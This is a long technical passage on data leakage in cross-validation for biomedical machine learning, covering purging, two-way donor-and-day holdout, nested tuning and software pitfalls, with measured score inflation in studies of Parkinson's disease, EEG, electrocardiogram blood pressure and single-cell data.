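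Splitting the data cleanly by day can still cause leakage when an outcome spans several days. Suppose a patient keeps a diary for 20 days, and the outcome for each day is whether a seizure follows within the next two. The test set is days 9 to 12. The outcomes for days 7 and 8 depend on days 9 and 10, which are in the test set, and the outcomes for days 11 and 12 depend on days 13 and 14. Purging removes days 7, 8, 13 and 14 from training. Marcos López de Prado developed the method in 2017 for financial data, and often added an embargo, which also drops a short stretch after the test period because effects can linger. An embargo of 5% of the 20 days would remove day 15 as well. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes an R package of the same name with settings for the prediction horizon, the purge and the embargo.

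The day 8 sample has to be purged in any case, because its outcome would not yet be known when forecasting from day 9 onwards. Whether to remove further days because they resemble the test days depends on how the model will be used. A wide gap makes the estimate too pessimistic if the clinic will have yesterday's measurements when it predicts today, but a gap of about a month is realistic if the model must run for a month without new data.

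### Holding out a donor and a day together

A test of prediction for an unseen donor on an unseen day must exclude from training all samples from that donor and all samples from that day. Grouped k-fold with a combined code such as "donor D, day 4" does not do this, because training still includes donor D on other days and other donors on day 4. It estimates the error for a missing donor-day combination, which is much easier to predict.

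Two-way holdout tests on one donor's cells from one day and drops every training cell that shares either the donor or the day. To test on donor D and day 4, the analyst trains on donors A, B and C on days 1 to 3, which is 9 of the 16 blocks. The test set is 1 block. The other 6 blocks, donor D on three earlier days and three other donors on day 4, go unused in training. Repeating this for all 16 blocks gives every cell one prediction:

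```
divide the donors into K parts and the days into L parts
for each part P of the donors:
    for each part Q of the days:
        test  = cells with donor in P and day in Q
        train = cells with donor not in P and day not in Q
        fit the preprocessing and the model on train
        store the predictions for test
score the stored predictions
```

Chiang, Kato and colleagues (2019), in *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, set out this scheme for economic data with two kinds of group, such as products and markets. With K parts in each direction, it needs K² fits, each using ((K − 1)/K)² of the data. Four parts require 16 fits on 56% of the data each, and ten parts require 100 fits on 81% each. In the grid, the expected error under two-way holdout is 7.67, a little above the 7.25 that a model trained on all 16 blocks would have on a new donor and a new day.

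*TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, used the scheme to choose between prediction models. It divided workers into five blocks and firms into five, then scored the models on each of the 25 combinations, excluding from training every record of any worker or firm in the combination being tested.

*On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) proves that two-way holdout is unnecessary when estimating a causal effect from data with two kinds of group. There the prediction model is only an intermediate step, and its overfitting has to stay small enough not to bias the estimated effect. The result doesn't help an analyst who wants to know the prediction error on a new donor and a new day, because a random split still estimates a different error.

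The six unused blocks can still be used for testing. The model trained on nine blocks can predict donors A, B and C on day 4 (seen donor, unseen day) and donor D on days 1 to 3 (unseen donor, seen day). If the analyst also holds out some cells from the nine training blocks, one fit gives a score for each of the four targets. Drug researchers do something similar. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) uses a separate test set for each of the four combinations of seen and unseen drug and protein.

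If the model will be used on new donors in the future, the training days should come before the test day, which leaves three training blocks for a test on day 2, six for day 3 and nine for day 4. If neighbouring days resemble each other, the analyst can also drop the days next to the test day from training. *Inference in High-Dimensional Panel Models* (2025) keeps the training and test sets free of shared groups and far apart in time. With only four days, this can remove most of the training data, so a test on donor D and day 2 that also drops days 1 and 3 leaves only three blocks, all from day 4.

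Most software does not offer two-way holdout. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, compared six other splitting tools, including scikit-learn, and found that none offered it. DataSAIL does, and it also handles groups that resemble one another, such as drugs with nearly the same structure, by clustering similar items and assigning whole clusters to folds. They proved that finding the best assignment is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, so DataSAIL looks for a good assignment that may not be the best. Korkmaz's package has a mode that applies donor and batch constraints together.

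The table matches each procedure to its target. The errors are those expected in the grid with unrelated days.

| Procedure | Prediction target | Expected error | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random k-fold | Seen donor, seen day | 1 | Tests no new donor or day |
| Grouped k-fold by donor-and-day block | Missing block | 1 if donor and day effects add, more otherwise | Donor and day both remain in training |
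| Grouped k-fold by donor, two folds | Unseen donor, seen day | 7 | Trains on fewer donors than the final model |
| Stratified grouped k-fold, two folds | Unseen donor, seen day | 7 | Cannot balance a class that few donors carry |
| Leave-one-donor-out | Unseen donor, seen day | 6.33 | One-class test sets, and one fit per donor |
| Leave-one-day-out | Seen donor, unseen day | 2.33 | Mixes interpolation with extrapolation |
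| Training on earlier days only | Seen donor, later day | 3, 2.5, then 2.33 | Early runs have little training data |
| The same with day 3 purged before a test on day 4 | Seen donor, day after a gap | 2.5 | Too strict if recent days will be available |
| Two-way holdout | Unseen donor, unseen day | 7.67 | Leaves 6 of 16 blocks out of training |

### Preprocessing and tuning inside the folds

Folds by donor or day prevent leakage only in the steps that the analyst runs after making them. Scaling estimates each gene's mean and spread, dimension reduction the main directions of variation, batch correction the shift in each batch, and feature selection how well each gene predicts the outcome. If the analyst fits any of these steps on the full data set, the test donor's data influence the features the model trains on. The analyst should fit each step on the training folds alone and apply it unchanged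 to the test fold. In scikit-learn, putting the steps in a *Pipeline* with the model does this automatically.

Feature selection is the most dangerous step because it uses the outcomes, and it can make random labels look predictable. Steps that ignore the outcomes are safer, but Korkmaz cites work by Moscovich and Rosset that found bias from these as well. Some steps, such as dividing a cell's gene counts by that cell's total, don't have to be done separately within each fold because they use no data from other cells.

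Batch correction is harder because the shift on an unseen day cannot be estimated from the training days. A clinic that processes one patient at a time cannot estimate this shift, so a test for that setting should not correct for it. A laboratory that measures a full batch before making predictions can estimate the shift from the new cells' features. The evaluation may then do the same for the test block, provided that it never uses the block's outcomes. A correction method that takes the diagnosis as an input, to preserve differences between sick and healthy people, violates that condition.

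Tuning raises the same issue. If an analyst tries 20 settings on the same folds and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Nested grouped cross-validation chooses the setting in inner folds and scores the choice in outer folds:

```
for each outer fold O of donors:
    rest = cells of all donors outside O
    for each candidate setting s:
        for each inner fold I of the donors in rest:
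            fit the preprocessing and the model with s on rest without I
            record the loss on the cells of I
    best = the setting with the lowest average loss
    refit the preprocessing and the model with best on all of rest
    store the predictions for O
score the stored predictions
```

The outer score then estimates the error of the full procedure, including the search for settings, on an unseen donor. Baygin and colleagues require the inner folds to contain whole donors too whenever a candidate model could use donor identity to make predictions. With a random inner split, the search may select settings that help the model recognise donors. The outer score would still be a valid estimate, but for a worse model. A model meant for donors already seen may need different inner folds.

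The number of fits is K_o(K_i·C + 1) for K_o outer folds, K_i inner folds and C candidate settings. With 20 settings, leave-one-donor-out at both levels of the grid takes 4 × (3 × 20 + 1) = 244 fits. Two-way holdout at both levels takes 16 × (9 × 20 + 1) = 2,896, and each inner model trains on only 4 of the 16 blocks. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) used ten outer and ten inner folds, or 100 partitions. Leaving out one person at both levels takes N(N − 1) partitions for N people, which is 870 for 30 people.

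The selected setting may differ between outer folds. In Korkmaz's demonstration on simulated data with almost no signal, the penalties selected for the same model in the three outer folds were 0.928, 0.838 and 0.003. Such scatter suggests that the inner folds carry little information about which setting is best. To build the model for use, the analyst repeats the selection on all the data and refits, and the outer score remains the estimate of that model's performance. An analyst who fixed every choice before seeing the data can skip the inner loop.

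### Errors that software does not catch

In scikit-learn, passing a number of folds to *cross_val_score* selects an ordinary or stratified k-fold split, either of which can put samples from the same donor in both the training and test sets. *StratifiedKFold* ignores donor codes and only issues a warning. *train_test_split* does not accept groups, so a single split by donor needs *GroupShuffleSplit*.

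Shuffling the rows and rerunning *GroupKFold* does not show how much a grouped score depends on the particular folds. The folds stay the same because they depend only on the donor codes and the number of cells per donor. Version 1.6 of scikit-learn added a *shuffle* option, off by default, which assigns donors to folds at random and uses *random_state* to produce different partitions. With the option on, the folds contain about equal numbers of donors but may differ greatly in number of cells. The function's reference page reverses this and says that the shuffled version balances the cells, while the user guide and the source code agree with each other. Analysts should check the documentation for their installed version. Having few donors also limits shuffling, since four donors allow only one partition into four folds and three into two equal folds. *StratifiedGroupKFold* shuffles only among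 donors whose class counts are equally imbalanced.

Donor codes can cause grouping errors without any warning. If one file calls a person "D1" and another calls the same person "donor_1", a grouped splitter treats the codes as two people and may put that person's data on both sides of a split. If two laboratories both number their donors from 1, different people share a code. This causes no leakage, but it leaves fewer groups than the study has. The analyst should map all codes to a single list before merging the files, then check that no person on that list appears on both sides of any split.

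An analyst cannot tell from a list of codes that one person joined two studies under different names, but can sometimes tell from the measurements. Korkmaz searched for nearly identical gene-expression profiles in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. Even with one whole study held out at a time, 21,435 pairs of near-duplicates had one member in the training set and the other in the test set. He thinks they are probably technical replicates or samples from the same patients in different studies. The count depends heavily on the similarity threshold, so some pairs may come from different people with similar tumours. Where the records confirm that two samples came from the same person, the analyst should give both the same donor code and remake the folds.

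## Measured inflation when donors are shared

Researchers can measure inflation by training the same model on the same data twice, once with a random split and once with a split grouped by donor. If nothing else changes, the gap between the scores is the effect of sharing donors. In several published comparisons something else did change, so it is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the split.

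### Parkinson's disease in voice, telemonitoring and blood data

Datta and Miranda Soberanis audited three public data sets on Parkinson's disease and found that model performance in each depended heavily on the evaluation procedure. A classifier that detects the disease from voice recordings had an AUROC (another name for the AUC) of 0.892 under a random split and 0.780 under a split grouped by person. A model that estimates symptom severity from voice recordings made at home had an R² of 0.105 under a random split and −0.037 under a grouped one. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain, and a negative value means that the model did worse than predicting the average for everyone. A classifier that uses gene activity in blood had an AUROC of 0.998 when the researchers chose the genes before splitting the data, and 0.711 when they chose them inside the training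 folds. The main model in all three cases was an elastic net, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients and sets some of them to zero.

The voice data contain 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. For the score of 0.892, the researchers split the recordings at random into 70% training and 30% test data, 20 times. For the score of 0.780, they used five folds that kept each person's recordings together, and gave extra weight to the rarer healthy class. The two scores therefore differed in grouping, splitting scheme and class weights. To isolate the effect of grouping, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that changes a single factor, using five folds, ten reshuffles and class weights for both the random and the grouped split. The random split again gave 0.892, but the grouped split gave only 0.693.

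The gap in the ablation is almost twice the headline gap, entirely because the grouped scores differ. The grouped score of 0.780 comes from a single division of people into folds, and it moved between 0.76 and 0.81 depending on how the computer ordered people with equal numbers of recordings. The ablation used ten divisions and pooled the predictions from all folds before computing the AUROC. Pooling can lower an AUROC when donors are few, as in the earlier four-donor example, but the average of the separate fold scores also fell with grouping, from 0.899 to 0.723. Every grouped score is above 0.5, so voice does carry some information about the disease. In the ablation, the random split doubled the model's apparent advantage over guessing, from 0.19 to 0.39.

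The table lists the comparisons with the 95% intervals that Datta and Miranda Soberanis calculated. Both kinds of split produce one held-out prediction for every recording, so for the pooled scores they drew people at random with replacement, computed the gap on those people's recordings, and repeated this 1,000 or 2,000 times.

| Data | What differed between the runs | Higher score | Lower score | Gap (95% interval) |
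|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, headline (AUROC) | Grouping, fold scheme, class weights | 0.892 | 0.780 | 0.112 |
| Voice, pooled (AUROC) | Grouping only | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.200 (0.087 to 0.330) |
| Voice, fold average (AUROC) | Grouping only | 0.899 | 0.723 | 0.175 (−0.021 to 0.371) |
| Telemonitoring, pooled (R²) | Grouping only | 0.106 | −0.065 | 0.171 (0.138 to 0.225) |
| Telemonitoring, fold average (R²) | Grouping only | 0.105 | −0.259 | 0.365 (−0.014 to 0.743) |
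| Blood, 50 probes (AUROC) | Gene selection before or after splitting | 0.998 | 0.711 | 0.287 (0.096 to 0.477) |

The telemonitoring data contain 5,875 recordings from 42 people, all with Parkinson's disease. Here even the main comparison changed only the grouping. With whole people held out, the model's predictions were off by an average of 9.12 points on the severity scale, against 8.91 points for predicting the training average for everyone. The voice features therefore did not help with new patients. A linear model with 18 features cannot memorise 42 people, but its coefficients can fit chance patterns among them. If the older people in this group happen to have worse symptoms, the model learns a slope for age that also fits test recordings from the same people. Age was the most influential feature in the model's predictions.

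The researchers also tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, in case the linear model was too simple to find a pattern that holds for new people. With whole people held out, the forest reached an AUROC of 0.829 on the voice data, below 0.892, and an R² of −0.483 on the telemonitoring data. They did not run the forest under a random split, so the audit does not show how much a flexible model gains from shared donors. The gain would probably be larger than for the linear model, because a forest can memorise individuals.

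The gap in the blood data has a different cause. Each of the 59 people gave one sample, so no split can put the same donor on both sides. Each sample has readings from 22,277 probes, each measuring the activity of a gene. The researchers ranked the probes by how strongly they differed between patients and healthy people, and kept the top 50. When they ranked them on all 59 people, the test people's diagnoses helped to choose the probes. Even if the disease had no effect on blood, about 22 probes would pass a significance threshold of 0.001 by chance. Ranking the probes by variance, which ignores the diagnosis, gave 0.502 on the full data and 0.518 inside the folds.

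In the blood data, diagnosis also appears to be confounded with recruitment wave. Codes in the file names suggested that the study had recruited people in two waves, one of which contained 22 patients and a single healthy person. Among the patients alone, gene activity predicted the wave with an AUROC of 0.906. A model could therefore get some diagnoses right by detecting the wave, and holding out whole people would not reveal this. In the other wave, with 18 patients and 18 healthy people, the AUROC for the diagnosis was still 0.838, so the disease signal does not depend on detecting the wave.

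### Brain recordings

EEG studies usually cut each person's recording into segments of a few seconds and treat every segment as a sample. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* compares five cross-validation schemes on such data, using four neural networks, three tasks and more than 100,000 trained models. The first task was to distinguish Parkinson's patients from healthy people, in a group of 81. The second was to sort 88 people into Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy. In the third, 106 healthy people moved their left or right fist or imagined doing so, and the network had to identify which fist it was and whether the movement was real or imagined.

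The table gives the median F1 score for ten random folds, then for ten folds that keep each person's data together. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and its maximum is 1.

| Network | Parkinson's disease | Alzheimer's disease | Fist movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 1.00, then 0.85 | 1.00, then 0.59 | 0.64, then 0.54 |
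| EEGNet | 0.99, then 0.79 | 0.98, then 0.55 | 0.57, then 0.55 |
| DeepConvNet | 1.00, then 0.52 | 1.00, then 0.55 | 0.65, then 0.56 |
| T-ResNet | 0.85, then 0.76 | 0.78, then 0.45 | 0.48, then 0.47 |

The inflation is 0.09 to 0.48 in the two diagnostic tasks and at most 0.10 for fist movements. Identifying the person is enough to determine the diagnosis but not the movement, because everyone in the movement task made all four movements.

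The random split also misranks the networks. DeepConvNet ties for first on Parkinson's disease under random folds but comes last when whole people are held out. The size of its drop is uncertain because its median accuracy on held-out people ranged from 53% to 74% across five random seeds, which change both the division of people into folds and the network's starting weights. The score in the table comes from the lowest of these runs. T-ResNet, the largest network, had the smallest inflation in all three tasks, so a bigger network does not always gain more from shared donors.

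Both scores in each cell of the table are also optimistic because the researchers, deliberately following a common practice, used the same fold to decide when to stop training and to score the result. When they used separate people for the two purposes, ShallowConvNet's F1 on Parkinson's disease fell again, from 0.85 to 0.76. The effect was stronger when they left out one person at a time. DeepConvNet then classified a median of 100% of a held-out person's segments correctly in the Parkinson's task. A person has only one diagnosis, so if the network's predictions for that person swing back and forth during training, stopping at the best moment amounts to picking the right answer. When the researchers used a separate person to decide when to stop, the score was higher for at most 2 of the 81 people, whichever network they used. Splitting folds by donor is therefore not enough if the held-out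 donor's data are also used to decide when to stop training.

A gap between two estimates does not show which is wrong, so the researchers set aside a tenth of the people, ran each form of cross-validation on the rest, and compared its estimate with the accuracy on the people set aside. They did this ten times with different people. Random folds greatly overestimated the accuracy, especially in the diagnostic tasks. Folds that kept each person's data together were off by 7 to 11 percentage points on average in the diagnostic tasks and by 2 to 4 in the movement task. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. They ran no significance tests, because folds share training data and the available tests compare two classifiers rather than two ways of splitting the data.

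Earlier work had already found gaps of this size. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained two published networks without changing their design. One was trained to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. It classified 99.8% of segments correctly under a random split, but only 53.0% when they held out whole people. The interval for the second figure included the 50% expected from guessing.

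The other network was trained to detect epileptic seizures in recordings from 14 patients. Its accuracy was 79.1% under a random split and 65.1% on held-out patients. Every patient had segments with and without seizures, so a patient's identity alone did not determine a segment's label. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned what a seizure looks like in each patient. That would be useful in a device adjusted to one person, but such a device would need many labelled recordings from every new user.

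Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 published studies that used neural networks on EEG to detect disorders. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. The review counted a study as using a random split if it cut recordings into segments and did not mention keeping each person's data together, so the 17 may leave out some studies that did so without reporting it. Eight of the ten authors worked for SPARK Neuro, which develops diagnostic aids for neurodegenerative disease and paid for the research.

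### Blood pressure and brain tumours

Inflation can be large even with thousands of donors. Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, tried to predict blood pressure from 30-second electrocardiograms. They had 124,427 recordings from 7,412 people, each with a blood pressure reading taken within three and a half minutes. The correlation between predicted and measured pressure was between 0.29 and 0.38 when whole people were held out, but between 0.56 and 0.65 when the recordings were split at random.

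The two runs also differed in how many recordings each person could contribute. In the grouped run, Mousavi and colleagues used at most six per person, so that a few frequent users would not dominate. They dropped this limit for the random split, and one person had 3,689 recordings. Dropping it gave the model more examples of the frequent users and gave those users more weight in the score, so part of the increase may come from the missing limit.

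With the grouped split, the model's predictions of systolic pressure in men were off by 11.82 mmHg on average, only slightly better than the 12.34 mmHg from predicting the training average every time. Mousavi and colleagues concluded that the electrocardiogram alone cannot give a reliable estimate of blood pressure. With the random split, the same features would have looked fairly promising.

The gap is smaller in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a benchmark on brain-tumour images. Grouping the folds by patient lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points for classifiers built on a fixed image network, and by 3.3 to 3.6 points when the researchers trained the network further on the tumour images. In the public data set behind these numbers, 79% of the test images had a copy in the training set, often mirrored or rotated, so the drop mixes the effect of duplicates with the effect of shared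 patients. The drop was concentrated in images that had a copy or another image from the same patient in training, as expected if the overlap caused it. It may be modest because the tumour is visible in many slices, which leaves less to gain from recognising the patient.

### Random and shuffled labels

Researchers can use the coin-flip labels described earlier as a control on real data, because any score above chance must then come from the model recognising donors.

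Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues ran this control on MRI scans in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021). Each three-dimensional scan yields many two-dimensional slices, and neighbouring slices from one brain look much alike. With random labels, networks reached about 96% accuracy when the slices were split at random and 50%, which is chance, when whole people were held out. If the networks behaved roughly like the nearest-neighbour classifier in the earlier calculation, 96% accuracy implies that they matched about 92% of the slices to the right person.

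On the real diagnoses, splitting by slice raised accuracy by 29% and 30% on two collections of Alzheimer's scans, and by 48% and 55% on two of Parkinson's scans. Yagis and colleagues found the effect especially severe in small data sets.

One set of random labels shows that a model can recognise people, but not whether it also uses real signs of disease. The shuffling test by Chaibub Neto and colleagues addresses both questions. Its full steps are:

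1. Split the recordings at random, ignoring who they come from, and keep this split for the whole test.
2. Train the classifier on the true diagnoses and record its AUC on the test recordings.
3. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, keeping a single diagnosis per person across training and test data.
4. Train the classifier from scratch on the shuffled diagnoses and record its AUC against the shuffled test labels.
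5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times to get a distribution of scores.
6. Check where the centre of the distribution lies. If it is well above 0.5, the classifier is recognising people.
7. Compare the true AUC with the distribution. The share of shuffled scores that are at least as high is the p-value for the claim that the classifier has learned something about the disease beyond recognising people.

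Step 3 shuffles the labels by person so that the shuffled scores still include any advantage from recognising people. If an analyst shuffled the labels recording by recording, each person would have a mixture of diagnoses, and recognising the person would no longer help. The shuffled scores would then fall to about 0.5, and the score of a classifier that only recognised people would look highly significant. The smartphone voice classifier described earlier failed the comparison with labels shuffled by person.

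The number of donors limits how low the p-value can be. With 11 sick and 11 healthy donors, there are 705,432 ways to assign the diagnoses. With two sick and two healthy donors there are only six, including the true one, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6. With four donors, the test can detect that a model recognises individual donors, but it cannot show convincingly that the model also detects disease.

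### Single-cell data

In single-cell studies, warnings about shared donors are more common than clean measurements of the inflation. *Donor-Aware scRNA-seq Benchmarks for IBD Classification* (Muhire, 2026) compares ways of detecting inflammatory bowel disease from the cells in gut biopsies. One data set had 30 donors, 18 with ulcerative colitis, and the other had 71 donors, 17 with Crohn's disease. Muhire warns that random splits of cells can produce AUROCs near 1 that would not hold for new patients, but reports only splits by donor, so the study gives no figure for the inflation.

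Most of the features, such as the share of each cell type in the biopsy, describe a donor rather than a cell. Each donor is then a single row and cannot be in both the training and test sets. With these features, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.956 on the colitis data. Muhire also shuffled the diagnoses among the donors 200 times. The shuffled scores averaged 0.522, as expected when donors are kept apart, but 5% of them were above 0.792, so with 30 donors a useless classifier can score well by chance.

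Muhire trained one part of the pipeline on cells from all 30 donors before making the folds. This part, scVI, is a neural network that compresses a cell's gene activity into 20 numbers. The classifier that used these numbers reached 0.931, which Muhire labels an approximate estimate. The harm may be small because scVI did not use the diagnoses, just as filtering genes by variance did no harm in the Parkinson's blood data. Muhire ran the shuffling test only on the cell-type shares, so it does not show how large the harm is.

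A classifier in the same study, trained on each donor's average activity for 1,000 genes, had an AUROC of 1.000 in every fold. Muhire attributes this to overfitting on 30 donors, but overfitting to the training donors normally lowers the score on held-out donors. A strong disease signal or a technical difference between the two groups of biopsies would explain the score better, and cross-validation by donor cannot distinguish between these explanations.

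A model can recognise a donor from gene activity. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), an audit of large single-cell models, tested whether a classifier could identify a cell's donor from features built from pairs of genes. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.87 for immune cells from 21 donors and 0.94 to 0.96 for lung cells from four. Four donors are easier to tell apart than 21, but the tissues also differ, so the number of donors may not fully explain the difference in AUC. Recognising donors would help a model predict a diagnosis, but it would help much less with cell type, since every donor has cells of many types.

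### Early evidence and comparisons between papers

Much of the concern in clinical machine learning goes back to a 2017 paper by Saeb and colleagues, which combined a paired comparison, a simulation and a review of published studies. The comparison used smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and climbing up and down stairs. A random forest had to identify the activity from 561 features. Under a random split, its error was 2% with data from only two people and stayed there as more were added. When all of a person's data was held out together, the error with two folds was 27% for two people and 9% for 30 people. With 30 people and 30 folds, it was about 7%. Judged by the random split alone, recruiting more people would have seemed pointless, although it cut the error on new people by two thirds.

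Their simulation generated the features of patients and healthy people from a formula. The value of feature n in record r of person s was

y = aβₛ + b·uₛₙ + c·vₛᵣₙ + d·εₙ

Here βₛ is 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, u is a random number drawn once for each person and feature, v is drawn anew for every record, and ε is the same for everyone. Saeb and colleagues set a to 0.5, so patients and healthy people differ by 1 on average in each of the ten features. They varied b and c from 0 to 2, where b controls how much people differ from one another and c controls how much one person's records vary.

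An extreme setting shows why the two splits can give such different error rates. If b is 2 and c is 0, all 100 records of a person are identical. Under a random split, the training data contain exact copies of the test records, so a classifier can make no errors. For a new person, the best possible rule is to remove the common term and add up the ten features. The sum averages 5 for patients and −5 for healthy people, with a standard deviation of 2√10, or about 6.3, so even this rule gets about 21% of new people wrong. A classifier trained on a few dozen people will do worse.

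For the review, Saeb and colleagues searched for studies that used smartphones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. They screened the first 200 of 369 search results and kept 62 papers, of which 28 used a random split and 34 held out whole people. Among the 47 papers from which they could extract an accuracy, the median error was 5.60% with a random split and 13.00% with people held out, a statistically significant difference. The two groups were cited about equally often, with medians of 9.0 and 10.5 citations respectively.

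These medians are weaker evidence about the size of the inflation than any of the paired comparisons. The 47 papers differ in the disease, the sensors, the number of people and the model, and the choice of split may be correlated with any of these. Suppose one team detects falls, an easy task, and reports an error of 3% under a random split but would get 4% on new people. Another team predicts depression, a hard task, and reports an error of 20% on new people. The published errors differ by 17 points, but the split accounts for only one of those points. Saeb and colleagues also had to mix measures, using accuracy where a paper gave it and an F1 score or the average of sensitivity and specificity where it did not. A significance test can show that the two groups of papers differ, but not that the split is the reason. In a paired comparison the task, the people and the model are the same on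 both sides, so their effects cancel. Datta and Miranda Soberanis chose their design for this reason.

The same problem arises with blood pressure. Mousavi and colleagues list an earlier study by Miao and colleagues that reported a correlation of 0.88 for systolic pressure, far above their own 0.29 to 0.35 on held-out people. Different splits could explain part of the gap. But Miao and colleagues studied intensive-care patients whose pressure was measured by a sensor inside an artery, while Mousavi and colleagues studied people who took their own readings at home with a cuff. Separating these causes would require running both kinds of split on the intensive-care data.

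## Measured inflation when days, sessions or recordings are shared

Samples taken in one laboratory session resemble each other even when they come from different donors, because they share a machine calibration and a batch of reagents. In recordings of a person, the person's body also changes during the session. In *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) list examples for EEG: electrodes shift on the scalp, nervous participants relax, tired ones grow drowsy, and eye strain leads to squinting, which adds muscle activity to the signal. These changes are slow, and together they can give every few minutes of a recording a combination of values that occurs at no other time, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

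Recognising when a sample was recorded helps a classifier only if time predicts the outcome. It does when researchers present conditions in blocks, such as four minutes of a hard task followed by four of an easy one. Every sample in a block has the same label, so a random split leaves each test sample with training samples that were recorded close to it in time and share its label. The same effect occurs when each donor has only one diagnosis, but with blocks it can occur in data from a single donor.

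Holding out donors does not remove this leakage if all donors share the same sessions. In the earlier grid, a split by donor gives an expected error of 6.33, compared with 7.67 for a new donor on a new day.

### Memory tasks presented in blocks

Schroeder and colleagues compared cross-validation schemes on EEG from 74 people in three studies of the n-back task, in which a person watches a series of letters or digits and responds when the current one matches the one shown n places earlier. A larger n demands more memory. For each person, a classifier was trained to distinguish two levels of difficulty from two seconds of EEG. The two-second windows did not overlap, so no test sample repeated any part of a training sample.

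The researchers divided each person's data into three sets, each containing both conditions, and scored four classifiers in four ways. In the strictest scheme, they trained on the first set and tested on the other two, as if a user calibrated a device and then wore it. In another, they held out one set at a time. The other two schemes used ten folds, cut either from the recording in time order or from shuffled samples. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

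| Classifier | First set only | One set held out | Ten folds in time order | Ten shuffled folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation pattern between electrodes | 59.4 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| The same in four frequency bands, with selected electrodes | 65.7 | 67.4 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Signal strength in four frequency bands | 62.5 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Learned electrode combinations (FBCSP) | 65.9 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 85.2 |

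Shuffled folds raised the accuracy of FBCSP by 19.3 percentage points over the strictest scheme, with a 95% interval of 17.5 to 30.4. The "up to 30.4%" in the paper's abstract is the upper end of that interval. Part of the gain could come from larger training sets, since the ten-fold schemes train on 90% of the data and the strictest scheme trains on a third. But doubling the training data from one set to two added only 1.7 to 3.9 points. Shuffled folds still added 15.4 points for FBCSP over the scheme that holds out one set at a time.

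Splitting the data into ten folds in time order, without shuffling, removed little of the inflation. The fold boundaries did not line up with the block boundaries, so blocks were often split between the training and test sets.

The best classifier also depended on the cross-validation scheme. FBCSP fits more to the training data than the others, because it learns its own combinations of electrodes and then selects features from them. On the harder contrast in each dataset, the second classifier in the table significantly beat all the others under the strictest scheme, but FBCSP significantly beat it under both ten-fold schemes. A laboratory that chose by ten-fold scores would have picked the classifier that gained most from recognising blocks. Readers often cannot tell which kind of split produced a published score. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review of this field in which 93% of studies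 named their cross-validation method but only 25% gave specific details of the split.

### Folds compared with a known accuracy

White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, designed an experiment to supply the true accuracy, which was unknown in the memory studies. Twelve people read, listened or rested in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds, in random order, for six minutes per task at each trial length. The researchers cut the recordings into five-second samples, giving 72 per task at each trial length. A five-second trial gives only one sample, and the order was random, so samples close in time are no more likely than others to come from the same task. A classifier therefore gains nothing by recognising when a sample was recorded. White and Power took the cross-validated accuracy on these short trials as the ground truth.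 This assumes that five seconds of listening look the same in the EEG at the start of a trial as they do 50 seconds in.

They then compared random folds with folds that keep each trial whole. The table shows their results averaged over three classifiers and four kinds of feature. For the last column, they swapped the labels of half the trials in each task, a control like the shuffling of diagnoses by person.

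| Tasks and trial length | Known accuracy | Random folds | Folds by trial | Random folds, shuffled trial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or rest, 15 s | 92.5 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 55.0 |
| Reading or rest, 60 s | 92.5 | 91.9 | 87.5 | 68.7 |
| Listening or rest, 15 s | 63.6 | 66.1 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Listening or rest, 60 s | 63.6 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 68.7 |

Random folds badly overestimated accuracy only when the tasks were hard to tell apart and the trials were long. Reading differs so clearly from rest that recognising trials could add little to the classifiers' accuracy. With 15-second trials, each trial had only three samples, and both kinds of fold gave estimates close to the true accuracy.

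The largest errors came from a nearest-neighbour classifier that used signal strength in five frequency bands to separate listening from rest in 60-second trials. The known accuracy was 62.8%, random folds gave 78.0%, and folds by trial gave 51.5%. The paper's abstract reports an overestimate of up to 25%, which is relative to the known accuracy, and an underestimate of up to 11%, which is in percentage points. The overestimate was 15.2 points, or 24% of the known accuracy, and the underestimate was about 11 points, or 18%.

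Folds by trial probably scored low because they tested a worse classifier. With six folds, the classifier trains on 60 trials per task when the trials are short, but on only five when they last 60 seconds. Five trials offer much less variety, so the classifier fits more of what is peculiar to each. The low score may therefore be a fair estimate for a device calibrated on five long trials, but an underestimate of what many short ones could achieve. White and Power accept part of this argument, since they write that folds by trial better reflect how a working device is trained and used.

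Their control on two public datasets shows how much trial recognition can raise accuracy. In the SEED dataset, 15 people watched film clips chosen to be positive, neutral or negative, and White and Power cut 185 one-second samples from each clip. With random folds, the nearest-neighbour classifier separated negative from neutral clips with 90.9% accuracy, and with 92.1% accuracy when the clip labels were shuffled. With whole clips held out, it got 51.7%. By the earlier formula for coin-flip labels, 92.1% implies that about 84% of samples had their nearest neighbour in their own clip. In the DEAP dataset, which has one-minute clips, accuracy with shuffled labels was 62% to 65%.

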